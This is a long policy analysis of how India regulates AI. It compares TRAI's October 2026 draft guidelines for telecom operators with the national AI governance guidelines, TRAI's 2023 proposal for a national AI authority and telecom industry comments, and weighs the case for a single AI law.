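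The committee also said that existing laws would work only if regulators enforced them promptly and predictably. A country with good laws but slow enforcement could follow every recommendation about using existing statutes and still leave people without a remedy for years.

For risks that no law covers yet, the committee recommended starting with voluntary measures, such as companies' own principles, technical standards, public commitments and audits. Firms that adopt them might get government certification, technical help or access to a regulatory sandbox, where a company can test a product under supervision with some legal protection. To hold firms to their promises, the committee suggested public transparency reports, outside auditors, hearings before regulators or parliamentary bodies, and scrutiny by competitors and civil society.

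Some voluntary measures may become mandatory as an industry matures, and sector regulators would then enforce them. The committee expected companies' experience with voluntary measures to supply the evidence for binding rules. A telecom regulator could, for example, spend two years watching how operators test their fraud filters and then require the tests that caught the most errors. This is a sensible way to write a rule, though errors would harm customers in the meantime.

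Under the guidelines, MeitY "may" publish a compliance schedule for this process within nine to twelve months, which AZB & Partners read as a promise to do so. Counted from the guidelines' release, that period ran from August to November 2026, and TRAI published its telecom draft near the end of it.

### The committee's advice to regulators

The final part of the guidelines advises any regulator writing AI rules to support innovation as well as control risk, keep its rules flexible and review them periodically. Regulators should give priority to real and present harm, or to threats to life, livelihood or well-being. They should choose the least burdensome instrument that will achieve their aim, from industry codes and technical standards up to binding rules. The committee also favoured "techno-legal" methods, which build legal requirements into a system's design so that the software enforces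 them.

TRAI followed some of this advice closely. It chose guidelines, which are near the lighter end of the range, and focused its reporting duty on serious incidents. It followed the advice on reviews less closely. Under the October draft, companies carry out a yearly review, but the committee also wanted regulators to revisit their own rules.

The October draft seems to conflict with the committee's advice that regulators avoid "compliance-heavy requirements", such as mandatory approvals, unless they are necessary. TRAI proposes that every AI system be approved before use, as EconoTimes reported. But the company's own officer would give the approval, so the requirement is much lighter than a licence from TRAI.

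TRAI can also point to the committee's exceptions. For critical sectors, the guidelines call for regular monitoring and testing, audit trails and reporting protocols. The committee named telecom networks as an example of critical infrastructure. On that reading, TRAI has good grounds for strict checks on software that manages network traffic, but weaker grounds for requiring formal approval of every customer-service chatbot. To follow the advice more closely, TRAI could let companies approve low-risk systems as a group.

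The techno-legal advice could help with a problem in the October draft, which is how people can supervise software that acts within seconds. The committee noticed the same problem in high-speed share trading, where a human supervisor is too slow to be useful, and suggested circuit breakers, automatic checks and limits built into the system. For example, traffic software could restore its previous settings without waiting for an engineer if failed calls in a district double within a minute.

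### From principles to telecom duties

TRAI's stated purpose is to implement the national guidelines consistently in telecoms, so each of their principles should have some counterpart in the October draft. The pairings below are judgements, because news reports describe the draft's duties without assigning them to principles.

| Principle | Closest duty in the October draft | How well they match |
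| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust is the Foundation | An AI policy that the board approves | Loosely: trust would have to come from all the duties together |
| People First | Staff monitor AI systems and intervene when they go wrong | Well on human control, less so on developing people's skills |
| Innovation over Restraint | Risk tiers, if a low tier means lighter checks | Loosely: the tiers can only limit the burden |
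| Fairness and Equity | A check for fair results before use | Partly: companies would have to decide what counts as fair |
| Accountability | The operator answers for its AI, including suppliers' systems | Well, but the operator carries nearly all of it |
| Understandable by Design | A way for customers to complain and get a remedy | Loosely: a remedy is different from an explanation |
| Safety, Resilience and Sustainability | Assessments before use, and records and reports of incidents | Well on safety and resilience, poorly on sustainability |

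The gap under "Understandable by Design" matters most to customers. Suppose a fraud filter blocks a shopkeeper's number. Under the national principle, she should be able to find out that software made the decision and roughly why. The complaints process in the October draft might restore her number without telling her either, and she would not know how to avoid being blocked again. According to The Pioneer, Lahoti says consumers' trust depends partly on transparency, so TRAI may be open to addressing this gap.

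Fraudsters could use a full explanation to stay just below the filter's thresholds, so TRAI could reasonably settle for less. It might require the company to tell the shopkeeper that an automated system flagged her number, give the general reason (such as an unusual number of short calls) and offer a review by a person.

The October draft follows the committee closely on accountability, but TRAI has shifted the emphasis. The committee wanted responsibility to vary with each party's function, the risk and the care it took, so the developer of faulty traffic software would bear some of the responsibility. The draft holds the operator fully accountable, because TRAI has no direct authority over most software developers. To make developers share responsibility, the government would have to amend a cross-sector law such as the Information Technology Act.

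Fairness should be easier to improve. The Telecommunication Engineering Centre has already issued a voluntary standard for assessing and rating the fairness of AI systems, and at the time of the guidelines it was working on another for robustness. If TRAI referred to the fairness standard in its final text, operators would have a common method for checking whether a filter treats migrant workers or rural customers worse than others. Someone would still have to decide how large a difference between groups is acceptable.

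On sustainability, the committee encouraged developers to use smaller models that need fewer resources. None of the duties reported from the October draft does much to promote this. The omission is fairly harmless, because operators pay their own electricity bills and so already have a reason to use less power.

The national guidelines and the October draft also treat incident reporting differently. The committee proposed a national database that would draw on smaller ones kept by regulators or other authorised bodies. It wanted companies to report incidents confidentially and without fear of penalties, reasoning that people are more honest about their mistakes when they won't be punished for what they report. Under the October draft, a company would report its most serious failures to TRAI, its regulator. TRAI needs those reports to protect customers, but company lawyers will vet them first,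 which may make them less candid. TRAI could reduce the problem by promising not to penalise companies on the basis of prompt and accurate reports, except in cases of serious negligence.

The pairing of principles and duties has also attracted legal commentary. *TRAI & AI* (Rai, 2026), published on the legal news site LiveLaw three days before comments closed, traces the draft to seven principles, evidently the national ones. Its full title presents the draft as a roadmap for AI governance in India.

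That is a bigger role than TRAI has given its draft, but parts of the draft would transfer easily to other sectors. A hospital or an insurer could adopt the board policy, the committee, the risk tiers and the incident reports with few changes. It would also inherit the draft's weak points, such as the lack of a duty to explain decisions, which is a nuisance when a phone company blocks a number but much more serious when an insurer refuses to pay for an operation.

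### Keeping regulators consistent

The obvious objection is that seven broad principles will produce different rules in every industry. If a supplier sells the same customer-service assistant to a bank, an insurer and a phone company, one regulator might class it as high-risk and another as low-risk. The supplier could face three kinds of assessment, three definitions of an incident and three reporting forms for one product.

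The guidelines show how regulators might diverge. The Reserve Bank's committee had recommended tolerance towards a financial company's first or one-off AI failure. The national committee noted this, stressed the rule of law and left each regulator to choose its own enforcement strategy. If the Reserve Bank adopts the recommendation and TRAI does not, a bank could get a warning for a mistake that would get a phone company penalised.

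Some of this variety is deliberate. The reason to use sector regulators is that an assistant with access to bank accounts should face stricter rules than one that explains data plans. The objection is stronger for differences that serve no purpose, such as incompatible forms or two meanings of "high-risk".

The committee proposed a small, permanent AI Governance Group to coordinate policy across ministries and regulators, study gaps in the law and issue guidelines on holding companies to account. It suggested that the Principal Scientific Adviser chair the group and listed fourteen institutions as possible members, including TRAI and DoT. A Technology and Policy Expert Committee would advise the group on new AI capabilities and risks. The AI Safety Institute would supply both bodies with risk assessments.

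The committee also planned a national framework for classifying AI risks, with contributions from each sector. Incident databases would share a format, so that reports from telecom and power companies could go into the same national system. The committee also wanted a circular listing the laws that apply to AI, which would save companies some legal fees.

By late 2026 the main bodies had been set up, at least formally. The AI Safety Institute was already running when MeitY released the guidelines. The Governance Group came later, and the February backgrounder still listed it as a recommendation. On 29 April, *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reported that the government had newly constituted an Artificial Intelligence Governance and Economic Group, advised by a separate Technology and Policy Expert Committee of IIT and industry representatives. This is almost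 certainly the proposed coordinator, the Governance Group, under a slightly different name. It is unclear whether the group or its expert committee has met, or whether either saw TRAI's draft before publication.

The extra word in the group's name reflects its duties beyond regulation. Aryan reports that officials expect it to direct funding to a few uses of AI in healthcare, agriculture and education, with measurable results within 12 to 18 months, and to plan retraining for people whose jobs AI may eliminate. Those tasks are worthwhile, but coordination between regulators could easily come last, because a minister will hear about a failed jobs programme long before anyone complains that two regulators have different incident forms.

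If the group does take this up, it should be good at settling formats and definitions, since regulators have little reason to fight over the columns in a database. It would have more trouble with disagreements over policy, because the guidelines describe no power for it to overrule a regulator, and TRAI and the Reserve Bank have their own statutes. If the Reserve Bank wanted leniency for first failures and TRAI did not, the group could convene them and publish a joint position if they agreed on one.

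TRAI has proposed its own three factors for sorting AI systems into tiers. Once operators have classified hundreds of systems that way, a different national framework would force them to start again. The group would cause the least disruption by comparing TRAI's tiers with those of other regulators before TRAI publishes its final version.

### Second thoughts about a separate law

The government has become less sure that existing laws are enough. At the launch in November 2025, MeitY's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, said the focus remained on "using existing legislation wherever possible", according to the Press Information Bureau. Rakesh Kumar (2026) reported in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* that by July 2026 Krishnan was saying that existing laws had dealt with the first challenges from AI but that India might need dedicated legislation as the risks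 changed.

On 8 October, the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, went further and said the time had come to regulate AI, according to Business Today's *‘Time has come’* (2026). Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026) reported that he promised a consultation paper within a month as the foundation of India's regulatory framework for AI. On 23 October he said the risks now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). A week later, TRAI published guidelines that implement the older policy.

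This change does not defeat the case for sector regulators. The committee based its view on the risks it saw in 2025, and its long-term plan included new laws if the risks grew. In IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026), Vaishnaw talks mostly about deepfakes, which spread across social media, messaging apps and phone calls and so are not confined to one industry. Parliament could pass a law on deepfakes and leave network software to TRAI. Vaishnaw also said that legislation alone could not govern AI and that industry would have to take the main responsibility for tackling the risks.

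The change weakens the claim that India can manage without a general AI law. The new coordinating group was supposed to make the sector approach work, but according to Aryan, unnamed senior officials expected it to push for a single legal framework for AI companies, including the developers of language models.

The consultation paper had not appeared by 6 December, a month after it was due. MeitY cited developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). TRAI can finish its guidelines without the paper, but it may have to revise them if a law follows.

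## The case for one AI authority across all sectors

TRAI argued for general AI regulation three years before the minister did. In July 2023 it advised the government to immediately set up a single statutory authority for AI across all industries.

The best reason for such an authority is that some uses of AI have no sector regulator. If a bank's software turns down a loan, the Reserve Bank can ask how the software works, but if a company uses similar software to turn down job applicants, India has no hiring regulator that can do the same. Even if every regulated industry had rules like the October draft, those applicants could still complain only to a court.

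### How a question about phone networks grew

DoT's June 2019 request concerned only one provision of the 2018 telecom policy, on using AI and big data to improve "quality of service, spectrum management, network security and reliability". The provision did not cover restraining AI, in telecoms or any other sector.

At TRAI's online conference with the industry in August 2020, speakers described future networks that would supply computing power and storage for other industries' AI as well as carrying their data. TRAI therefore widened the scope of its *Consultation Paper on Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Big Data in Telecommunication Sector* (2022) to include other sectors that telecom networks could help. It asked whether AI needed an authority for telecoms or a common one for every sector, and whether an existing law could accommodate it. TRAI already leaned towards a new law because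 of what other countries were doing.

The foreign examples supported a single AI authority less than they appeared to. TRAI listed 13 countries and the European Union, and gave the UK, Japan, Singapore and Saudi Arabia as examples of countries with a separate body for AI. But it described these bodies as existing for "AI development", which is different from regulating AI. Most of the others on the list had given the work to existing ministries.

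TRAI extended the comment period by four weeks, received 22 sets of comments and held an open online discussion on 17 February 2023. Several respondents thought it was too early to regulate AI in telecoms.

By then OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and TRAI noted that the debate over regulation had picked up pace. Although DoT had asked about spectrum management, TRAI's *Recommendations on Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Big Data in Telecommunication Sector* (2023) include Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end the human race and a March 2023 open letter asking laboratories to stop training the most powerful systems for six months.

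### The authority that TRAI designed

TRAI's proposed regulator, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority of India (AIDAI), began as a proposal for a data agency. In November 2022 TRAI recommended a statutory Data Digitization and Monetization Council, which would encourage governments and companies to digitise, share and sell their data, and would write rules for using it ethically. Eight months later TRAI renamed the proposed council AIDAI and added regulating AI to its work.

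AIDAI would have the power to make regulations on AI. It would define the principles of responsible AI and decide which applied to each use. It would publish a model governance framework and model ethical codes, which companies and public bodies could adopt. It could set up sandboxes for testing new products. It would have to consult openly on all its regulatory decisions.

On other subjects, including enforcement, AIDAI would only make recommendations to the government. It could make a regulation that barred lenders from using untested models, but TRAI proposed no power to fine a lender that ignored the regulation or to make the lender switch the model off. Parliament could have added such powers when it wrote the law. Without them, AIDAI would have had to rely on the courts or on the sector regulators it was supposed to improve on.

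The data work created another difficulty, because AIDAI would try to get more data to companies and researchers while also protecting people from what those companies did with it. If a state government wanted to share hospital records, with the names removed, to train a diagnostic model, AIDAI's data-sharing officials would want the project to go ahead, while their colleagues would have to ask whether anyone could identify the patients. One organisation can do both jobs, but officials who reject projects need some protection from colleagues who have data-sharing targets.

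### Binding duties for high-risk uses

TRAI wanted the law to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and it sorted them by risk:

- High-risk uses, for example in law enforcement, education, employment, credit and healthcare, would have to meet mandatory requirements before anyone deployed them.
- Limited-risk uses, such as a chatbot, would have lighter duties, mainly to be transparent.
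- Uses with minimal or no risk would have very few rules, or none.

TRAI formally recommended "legally binding obligations" on high-risk uses of AI that directly affect people. Its risk classes resemble those in the EU's draft AI Act, which TRAI had studied, except that TRAI's scheme has no class of banned uses. The EU draft proposed to ban a few, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour.

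TRAI, however, wrote that nobody should deploy a high-risk system "without being fully sure" that it was safe and ethical. Taken literally, this standard would keep almost all medical AI out of hospitals, because software that reads X-rays will miss some tumours, as radiologists do. A workable law would have to set an acceptable rate of missed tumours, and probably compare the software with radiologists.

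TRAI borrowed its five principles from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that had adopted them in 2019. The principles, which the G20 had also drawn on, cover inclusive growth, human-centred values and fairness, transparency and explainability, robustness and safety, and accountability. TRAI suggested applying all five to high-risk uses but only transparency and explainability to low-risk ones.

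Oddly, under the suggested scheme, a chatbot that pretended to be human would break the AI rules, but one whose poor security exposed customers' bills would not, although it might well break other laws. TRAI described the scheme as "only suggestive" and left AIDAI to improve it.

The principles would apply from a system's design through its later refinement. AIDAI could therefore have imposed requirements on both the developer and the company using the system, which TRAI cannot do through telecom guidelines.

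### The advisory body, and who would do the work

A Multi Stakeholder Body of up to 16 members would advise AIDAI: six from government departments, four from industry, two academics, a lawyer, a cybersecurity expert and up to two others. TRAI reserved no seat for consumers or for another sector regulator, though either could have taken one of the two open places. It did give the Ministry of Home Affairs a seat, which might have made it awkward for the body to advise on police use of face recognition, one of the uses that most needs an independent regulator.

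TRAI then recommended that it take on AIDAI's work itself. It argued that too many statutory bodies cause confusion, and that Parliament should therefore amend the TRAI Act to let the existing organisation handle AI. In its press release the same day, TRAI (2023) described AIDAI's functions at length but left out this recommendation.

TRAI could have started work much sooner than a new body. But a telecom regulator would then have been responsible for the AI that hospitals use to diagnose patients and banks use to assess borrowers, and TRAI would have known as little about medicine as any new authority. TRAI was also recommending a large increase in its own powers, which is a reason to read its arguments with some care.

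TRAI wanted MeitY to be the administrative ministry for AI, but its telecom work falls under the Ministry of Communications. One organisation would therefore have dealt with two ministries, which might have disagreed about how it should divide its time.

### Why TRAI rejected a telecom-only framework

In the letter accompanying its recommendations, TRAI reasoned that AI affects healthcare, finance, transport, education and agriculture as well as telecoms, so it should not treat a telecom framework "in isolation". AI's use across many sectors is weak support on its own for a single authority, because computers are used in all those sectors too and India has no regulator for computers.

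TRAI's better argument was that many AI risks fall outside the remit of every existing regulator. Its examples were biased algorithms, relationships between humans and machines, and existential risks from a future superintelligence.

Bias is only partly outside sector regulators' remit. The Reserve Bank can deal with a biased credit model, but none of them covers a biased hiring tool. People's relationships with machines fit TRAI's argument better. If a teenager becomes dependent on a companion chatbot, the phone company has only carried the messages, and TRAI has no obvious power over the company that designed the chatbot.

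Superintelligence is the clearest gap in regulation by sector, since the danger could arise in a developer's laboratory before any bank or phone company had used the system. But AIDAI would have been poorly placed to deal with it, because TRAI wanted it to regulate uses, and a developer still training a model might have had no use to classify. TRAI also wanted India to help create a global agency for AI. It quoted Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had suggested modelling one on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

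After describing these gaps, TRAI called regulation across sectors "a possible option", and in the next paragraph it found "an urgent need" for it. It did not estimate what a single authority would cost, or compare such an authority with the cheaper remedy of giving existing regulators more powers and filling the gaps between them.

The government think tank NITI Aayog had already proposed something close to that remedy in 2021. It suggested that sector regulators continue to oversee AI in their own fields, with help from an independent advisory council on ethics and technology. The UK government had also decided to let existing regulators apply its AI principles. TRAI described both approaches in its recommendations but did not explain in detail why they would fail in India. India's 2025 national guidelines later took much the same approach.

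TRAI also did not say whose decision would prevail if AIDAI and another regulator disagreed. It wanted AIDAI to collaborate with sector regulators, but listed this among the activities AIDAI "may take up". If the Reserve Bank had allowed a lender to use a credit model that AIDAI classed as unsafe, the lender would not have known which decision to follow. Unless Parliament had settled the question before AIDAI opened, a lender would have had to pay for the courts to settle it.

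This suggests that TRAI had a stronger case for filling gaps in regulation than for putting a new regulator above the Reserve Bank, although it does not solve the hiring problem.

### What the government did with the recommendations

TRAI addressed its recommendations to the Secretary of the Ministry of Communications because DoT had asked for them. But MeitY leads AI policy, so DoT could not carry out most of what TRAI proposed.

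This route can be slow. In July 2018 TRAI issued recommendations on privacy and the ownership of telecom data, which were relevant to the data protection law that MeitY was preparing. DoT did not forward them to MeitY until 23 September 2020. In 2023 TRAI was still asking DoT to implement the parts that DoT could handle alone.

The AI recommendations seem to have moved at a similar pace. On 22 August 2025, 25 months after TRAI sent them, its chairman told the news agency ANI that the government was reviewing them, Lokmat Times reported. By then, two years of progress in AI had made some of the text outdated, such as its treatment of ChatGPT as a recent arrival.

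Less than three months later, MeitY published the national guidelines, in which it rejected a separate AI law for the time being. This left AIDAI without a legal basis. The government didn't have to accept TRAI's advice, and it is unclear whether it ever formally answered. By late 2026 it had in effect chosen a different approach. AIDAI does not exist, but the coordinating group that the government set up in April 2026 has an expert committee of academics and industry representatives, rather like the advisory body TRAI wanted.

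### The 2023 proposal and the October draft

TRAI's two plans both use terms such as risk classes, accountability and human oversight, but they differ on most of the points that would matter to a company.

| | 2023 proposal | October draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whose AI | Companies and public bodies in every sector | Companies with a telecom licence or authorisation |
| Who makes the rules | AIDAI, under a new or amended statute | TRAI |
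| Who decides the risk class | AIDAI, for each type of use | The company, for each system |
| Risk classes | High, limited, and minimal or none | High, medium and low |
| Main test of risk | Direct effect on people | Importance to the network, financial and operational outcomes, effects on consumers |
| Legal force | Binding for high-risk uses | Guidelines |
| Explaining decisions | Expected at both high and low risk | Not among the reported duties |

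The risk tests could classify the same software differently. Software that manages network traffic does not decide any individual's loan, job or treatment, so AIDAI might not have classed it as high-risk, even though a software failure could cut off a whole district. Under the October draft, it is an obvious candidate for the high tier because the network depends on it.

A fraud filter can take away a particular person's phone number, which is close to the kind of direct effect TRAI had in mind in 2023. AIDAI could have classed all such filters as high-risk with one decision. Under the October draft, each operator would classify its own filter, and some could rate theirs "medium".

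The choice would affect many people. In February 2026 Lahoti said operators were flagging or blocking nearly 400 million suspected spam calls and messages a day, according to a transcript in Digital Watch's *Trusted Connections* (2026).

The older proposal also offered more protection to people whom a filter blocks by mistake. Under the OECD's transparency principle, which TRAI adopted, companies should give people harmed by a decision plain information about the factors behind it, so that they can challenge it. News reports of the October draft mention no such duty.

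On other points, the October draft is stricter than the 2023 proposal, which would have let companies use minimal-risk AI with few or no rules. TRAI now wants every AI system approved by an officer before use, as EconoTimes reported, and every incident recorded. It has replaced its proposal for a binding law on high-risk AI across the economy with draft guidelines for nearly all AI in telecoms.

TRAI has also come to rely more on companies. In 2023 it objected that the government can't directly enforce self-regulation and that outsiders struggle to check whether companies comply. The same objection applies to much of the October draft, because each company writes its own policy, chooses the risk tier of its systems, approves them and rates the severity of incidents. Reports of serious incidents give TRAI some outside oversight, but only after something has gone wrong and the company has rated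 it as serious.

TRAI's telecom-specific advice in 2023 mostly called for more use of AI. It wanted DoT and the operators to check in real time how many SIM cards each person held, and DoT's security centre to use AI to detect attacks on networks. It also asked for changes to telecom law and licences so that it could direct operators to scan bulk messages for suspicious patterns. It left control of AI to AIDAI. Without AIDAI, another body had to write rules for the AI that TRAI had been encouraging.

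### Whether TRAI has explained the change

In 2023, TRAI considered a framework for telecoms alone inadequate, and it has apparently not explained why one is adequate in 2026. IANS reported that TRAI's stated aim for the October draft is to apply the national guidelines consistently, which explains why telecom companies need their own version but not why TRAI changed its position.

Lahoti has presented the two as a continuous policy. According to Digital Watch, he said in his February speech that the 2023 recommendations had proposed a risk-based framework "for AI in telecom". But TRAI had proposed a framework for every sector and argued specifically against one for telecoms. Lahoti may have picked out the part that concerned his telecom audience, but his summary made the change look smaller than it was.

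The most likely explanation is that TRAI did what it could on its own. It could recommend AIDAI, but only Parliament could create it, and the government showed no sign of asking Parliament to do so. Once MeitY had told sector regulators to apply the national principles, TRAI had a good reason to start work on its own guidelines.

The change probably started before MeitY's guidelines, though. In July 2023 TRAI listed sandboxes among the things AIDAI might set up. In April 2024 it recommended a telecom sandbox where companies could test AI on live networks, and this sandbox did not depend on the rest of AIDAI.

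TRAI may still want AIDAI, the national AI authority it proposed in 2023. The October draft would not prevent its creation, since AIDAI was always meant to work with sector regulators and could later take over telecom companies' risk tiers and incident records. The government is considering an AI law again, so it would be useful for TRAI to say whether its 2023 advice stands. TRAI has now proposed both a national authority and a set of industry guidelines, and it ought to have a view on how they would work together.

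### Proposals for a law in 2026

The most influential person now calling for an AI law is the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, whose ministry had preferred to rely on existing laws a year earlier. On 30 March, a parliamentary committee presented a report on the impact of AI in government ministries and departments (Lok Sabha Secretariat, 2026).

Parliament could pass an AI law without creating a new authority. The law could define high-risk uses, set duties for them and leave TRAI, the Reserve Bank and other regulators to enforce those duties in their own industries. This would address much of TRAI's 2023 argument, because the duties would be binding and the definitions would be the same in every industry. It would also avoid a dispute between AIDAI and the Reserve Bank over credit models.

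The rejected job applicants are harder to help without an authority. Parliament could give them a right to an explanation and let them go to court. But most would never learn that software had made the decision, and the few who did would have to sue a large company over a job they might not have got anyway. An official with the power to inspect the hiring software of a hundred companies might find in a month that it was rejecting nearly everyone over fifty, a pattern no applicant could have seen from their own rejection.

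That official could work for a much smaller body than the AIDAI that TRAI proposed in 2023. It could cover only the uses of AI that no sector regulator supervises, such as hiring or companion chatbots, and leave banks and phone companies to their existing regulators. The Reserve Bank would then have less reason to oppose it.

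## The case for light duties on companies

When TRAI asked the industry in 2022 whether India needed an AI regulator, Reliance Jio (2022), the country's largest mobile operator, said it did not. Jio also called an AI law "premature", because the technology was at an early stage and a law could stifle innovation. On this view, AI changes too fast for detailed rules, and companies should manage its risks through voluntary commitments and the duties they already have.

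The date of Jio's comments helps its argument. Jio sent them on 4 November 2022, 26 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If TRAI had written detailed rules from what the industry told it that autumn, they would probably have covered network software well and customer-service chatbots badly. The government later made a similar argument. At the launch of the national guidelines, its Principal Scientific Adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood, promised sandboxes and "risk mitigation within a flexible, adaptive system", according to the Press Information Bureau (2025).

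### What the industry told TRAI in 2022

Jio mainly argued that telecom companies already had enough duties. Under their licences, they could not share a customer's personal data for AI without consent, and they could use it only for the purpose they had collected it for. Rules on consumer protection, cybersecurity and competition also applied. Jio concluded that the risks of AI in telecoms were "minimal".

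That argument is reasonable for privacy but less so for network failures. A consent rule does not protect a district when traffic software moves its network capacity elsewhere. Jio also had an interest in the answer, because it wanted to loosen some of the licence terms it cited as protection. It called the limit on how operators use customers' data the biggest roadblock to AI in India and asked for freedom to build AI models from telecom data without additional restrictions.

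Jio proposed that Parliament first pass a data protection law and that the government settle how companies may share data that doesn't identify anyone, such as traffic totals. The government would then set up an advisory body without statutory powers, with members from industry, universities, the law and government. This body would write principles for responsible AI and help sector regulators identify risks and apply the principles. Jio suggested that TRAI should consider making any recommendations on AI in telecoms only after that.

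TRAI sent its recommendations in July 2023, without waiting for Parliament to pass the Digital Personal Data Protection Act the following month. By October 2026, India had most of what Jio had asked for, at least on paper: the data law, a set of national principles, and an expert committee advising the government's coordinating group on AI. Operators that still think TRAI is moving too early therefore need a reason other than the absence of these measures.

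Jio wanted each sector regulator to deal with AI in its own field, and it accepted that sector rules might be necessary later. This position is close to the policy MeitY adopted in 2025.

The Broadband India Forum (BIF), an industry policy group, gave TRAI a long list of uses for AI in telecoms, from planning radio sites to helping customers choose a tariff. It expected operators to train traffic software on old records first, and later versions to learn from the live network and keep adjusting themselves. BIF and Jio both named shortages of AI expertise, good data and suitable computing equipment as obstacles.

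BIF cited the principles Google and Microsoft had written for their own AI as examples of companies governing themselves. Chandra (2022), an individual who answered the same consultation, listed telecom companies abroad: Vodafone had published an AI framework, BT a policy on responsible business and SK Telecom a human rights policy that covers AI. These documents are evidence that operators will write AI policies without a regulator ordering them to, but weaker evidence that operators follow them. A company can also rewrite a voluntary policy whenever it becomes inconvenient.

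### The safeguards Jio endorsed

Jio opposed new rules, but it described in some detail how a responsible company should run its AI. In places, that description went further than the October draft does in newspaper accounts.

| | Jio's comments in 2022 | October draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human oversight | For high-risk uses | For all AI systems |
| Records | Of the data, the process and the AI's decisions | Of incidents and complaints of harm |
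| Explaining decisions | Yes, without disclosing code | Not among the reported duties |
| When the AI fails | It switches to fixed rules or asks a person before continuing | Staff intervene |
| Who writes the principles | An expert body that includes industry | TRAI, applying MeitY's principles |

The row on records is the most useful to TRAI. Jio wanted companies to document AI decisions so that they could find out why a decision was wrong and prevent similar errors. Lahoti asked for such logs in September 2026, but they seem to be missing from the draft. TRAI could add them, at least for high-risk systems, and cite Jio, the country's largest operator, in support. But Jio offered these safeguards as principles and may like them less as duties to a regulator.

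### Reactions to the October draft

News coverage up to early December 2026 includes no response to the October draft from operators, COAI, equipment makers, technology trade bodies or consumer groups, so the industry's actual objections are unknown. The coverage also includes no mention of an extension to the 27 November deadline.

COAI, the operators' trade body, did comment earlier in the year on TRAI's March draft of new spam rules. COAI (2026) offered an "alternate framework" in which operators would pursue TRAI's aims with the AI spam detection they already run. It accepted TRAI's goal but wanted its members to choose how to meet it. Operators could take the same position on the October draft, but the spam comments don't show that they have.

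The practical objections that follow arise from the 2022 comments and from the draft's own terms.

### Cost for small companies

Baburajan (2026), in *TRAI Proposes AI Guidelines for Telecom Operators*, says the guidelines could make operators spend more on risk management, internal audits, cybersecurity and training. India's many small internet providers often lack the auditors and lawyers that Jio, Airtel, Vodafone Idea and the state-owned operator BSNL already employ.

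At a provider with twelve employees and one rented chatbot, the owner would probably be the officer who approves the chatbot, the senior executive who heads the committee and half the board. The same person would then sign a document at each of the three levels of control, which would take time without protecting anyone.

News reports mention no exemption for small companies, so this objection seems sound. Exempting companies based on size alone would be a mistake, because a small provider may run the only connection to a hospital in a hill town. TRAI could instead excuse a company from forming a committee if it has few customers and uses only low-risk AI. The company would still have to record incidents, which is little work if it runs only one chatbot.

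### Approval of every system

Jio told TRAI that a "one-size-fits-all approach is not sustainable" and that regulation should depend on the type of risk. According to Digital Watch, TRAI apparently still agreed in February 2026. Yet under the October draft, an officer would have to approve even the simplest chatbot.

The approval itself is a small burden. Kumar reported that companies would have to put every system into a risk tier, so somebody must look at each one anyway. Adding a signature takes minutes, and the company ends up with a list of the AI it uses.

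The assessments before use are the expensive part, and newspapers report no lighter version for low-risk systems. If an operator introduced 150 low-risk systems in a year and each of the three assessments took one employee five working days, the total would be 2,250 working days, or a year of full-time work for about ten people. A short form that took half a day per system would reduce that to 75 days. These numbers are invented, but the gap would be large under most plausible assumptions. TRAI could answer this objection by stating in the final text which assessments each risk tier needs.

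The draft is harder to apply to the kind of traffic software that BIF expected. EconoTimes reported that companies must also repeat the assessments before modifying a system, but software that learns from the live network changes continually. An operator could only assess the limits within which the software may change, and test regularly that it has stayed within them. Unless TRAI accepted that as compliance, the draft would in effect prohibit a technique that the industry was already planning for in 2022.

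### Models that operators cannot inspect

Baburajan notes that the large operators buy from many equipment makers, software developers and cloud companies. An operator might reasonably object to being held responsible for a model whose maker won't let anyone examine how it works.

The draft's wording weakens this objection somewhat. According to EconoTimes, companies would be accountable for a system's outcomes. An operator can measure outcomes without seeing any code, for example by counting dropped calls or checking a sample of blocked numbers by hand. Jio itself argued in 2022 that a company should be able to explain an AI system without opening its code.

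Testing from outside will miss some rare failures. The fallback that Jio described would help, because an operator can build it without understanding how the model works. If the traffic software proposes something far outside the normal range, a simpler program with fixed rules takes over until an engineer has looked at the problem.

Some failures would get past both the tests and the fallback. Holding the operator fully responsible for those seems harsh, and the national guidelines recommended considering how much care a company took. TRAI could say that it will be more lenient with companies that tested properly, kept a fallback and reported promptly. It is hard to judge how much this matters because news reports do not mention what an operator would pay, if anything, when TRAI holds it accountable.

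### Confidentiality of incident reports

A good incident report explains exactly how a network failed, which an attacker would also want to know. The report would also interest competitors, and it may contain a supplier's technical secrets that the operator has agreed by contract not to share.

Newspapers do not report who could see the reports that companies send to TRAI. Free Press Journal mentions only a prescribed format, which TRAI has yet to publish. The Right to Information Act, 2005, lets citizens request documents from public bodies. It exempts trade secrets unless an authority finds that the public interest requires their release, so a company could not be sure that its report would stay private. The company may also have to report the same incident to other public bodies, and each extra copy would make a leak more likely.

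This is probably the easiest of the four objections to meet. TRAI could ask for a confidential technical report and a short public notice that gives the type of system, the number of people affected and the length of the disruption. It could also warn other operators that use the same product. Keeping everything secret would benefit the company whose system failed, but its competitors might later suffer the same failure.

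### Why promises may not be enough for phone networks

These objections are mostly reasons to adjust the draft. The broader claim that companies can govern their own AI is harder to defend for a telephone network, because the operator bears only part of the harm when the network fails. If traffic software cuts off a district for three hours, the operator may owe rebates and lose some customers, but it does not compensate a patient whose ambulance arrived late or a shop that lost card sales. A company that considered only its own losses would test its software less than the public would want. According to Kumar, TRAI has also warned that malfunctioning AI could threaten critical infrastructure.

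Competition does little to correct this. Customers can compare operators on price and coverage but not on how carefully each tested its software, and most use Jio or Airtel.

Another difficulty is that people harmed by spam filters may never find out. Under TRAI's March proposal, a caller could lose a phone connection because an operator's AI flagged the number, even if no subscriber had complained, according to PSU Watch's *TRAI proposes disconnecting pesky callers' services based on telcos' AI spam alerts*. The caller would also lose any other connections, including ones nobody had misused.

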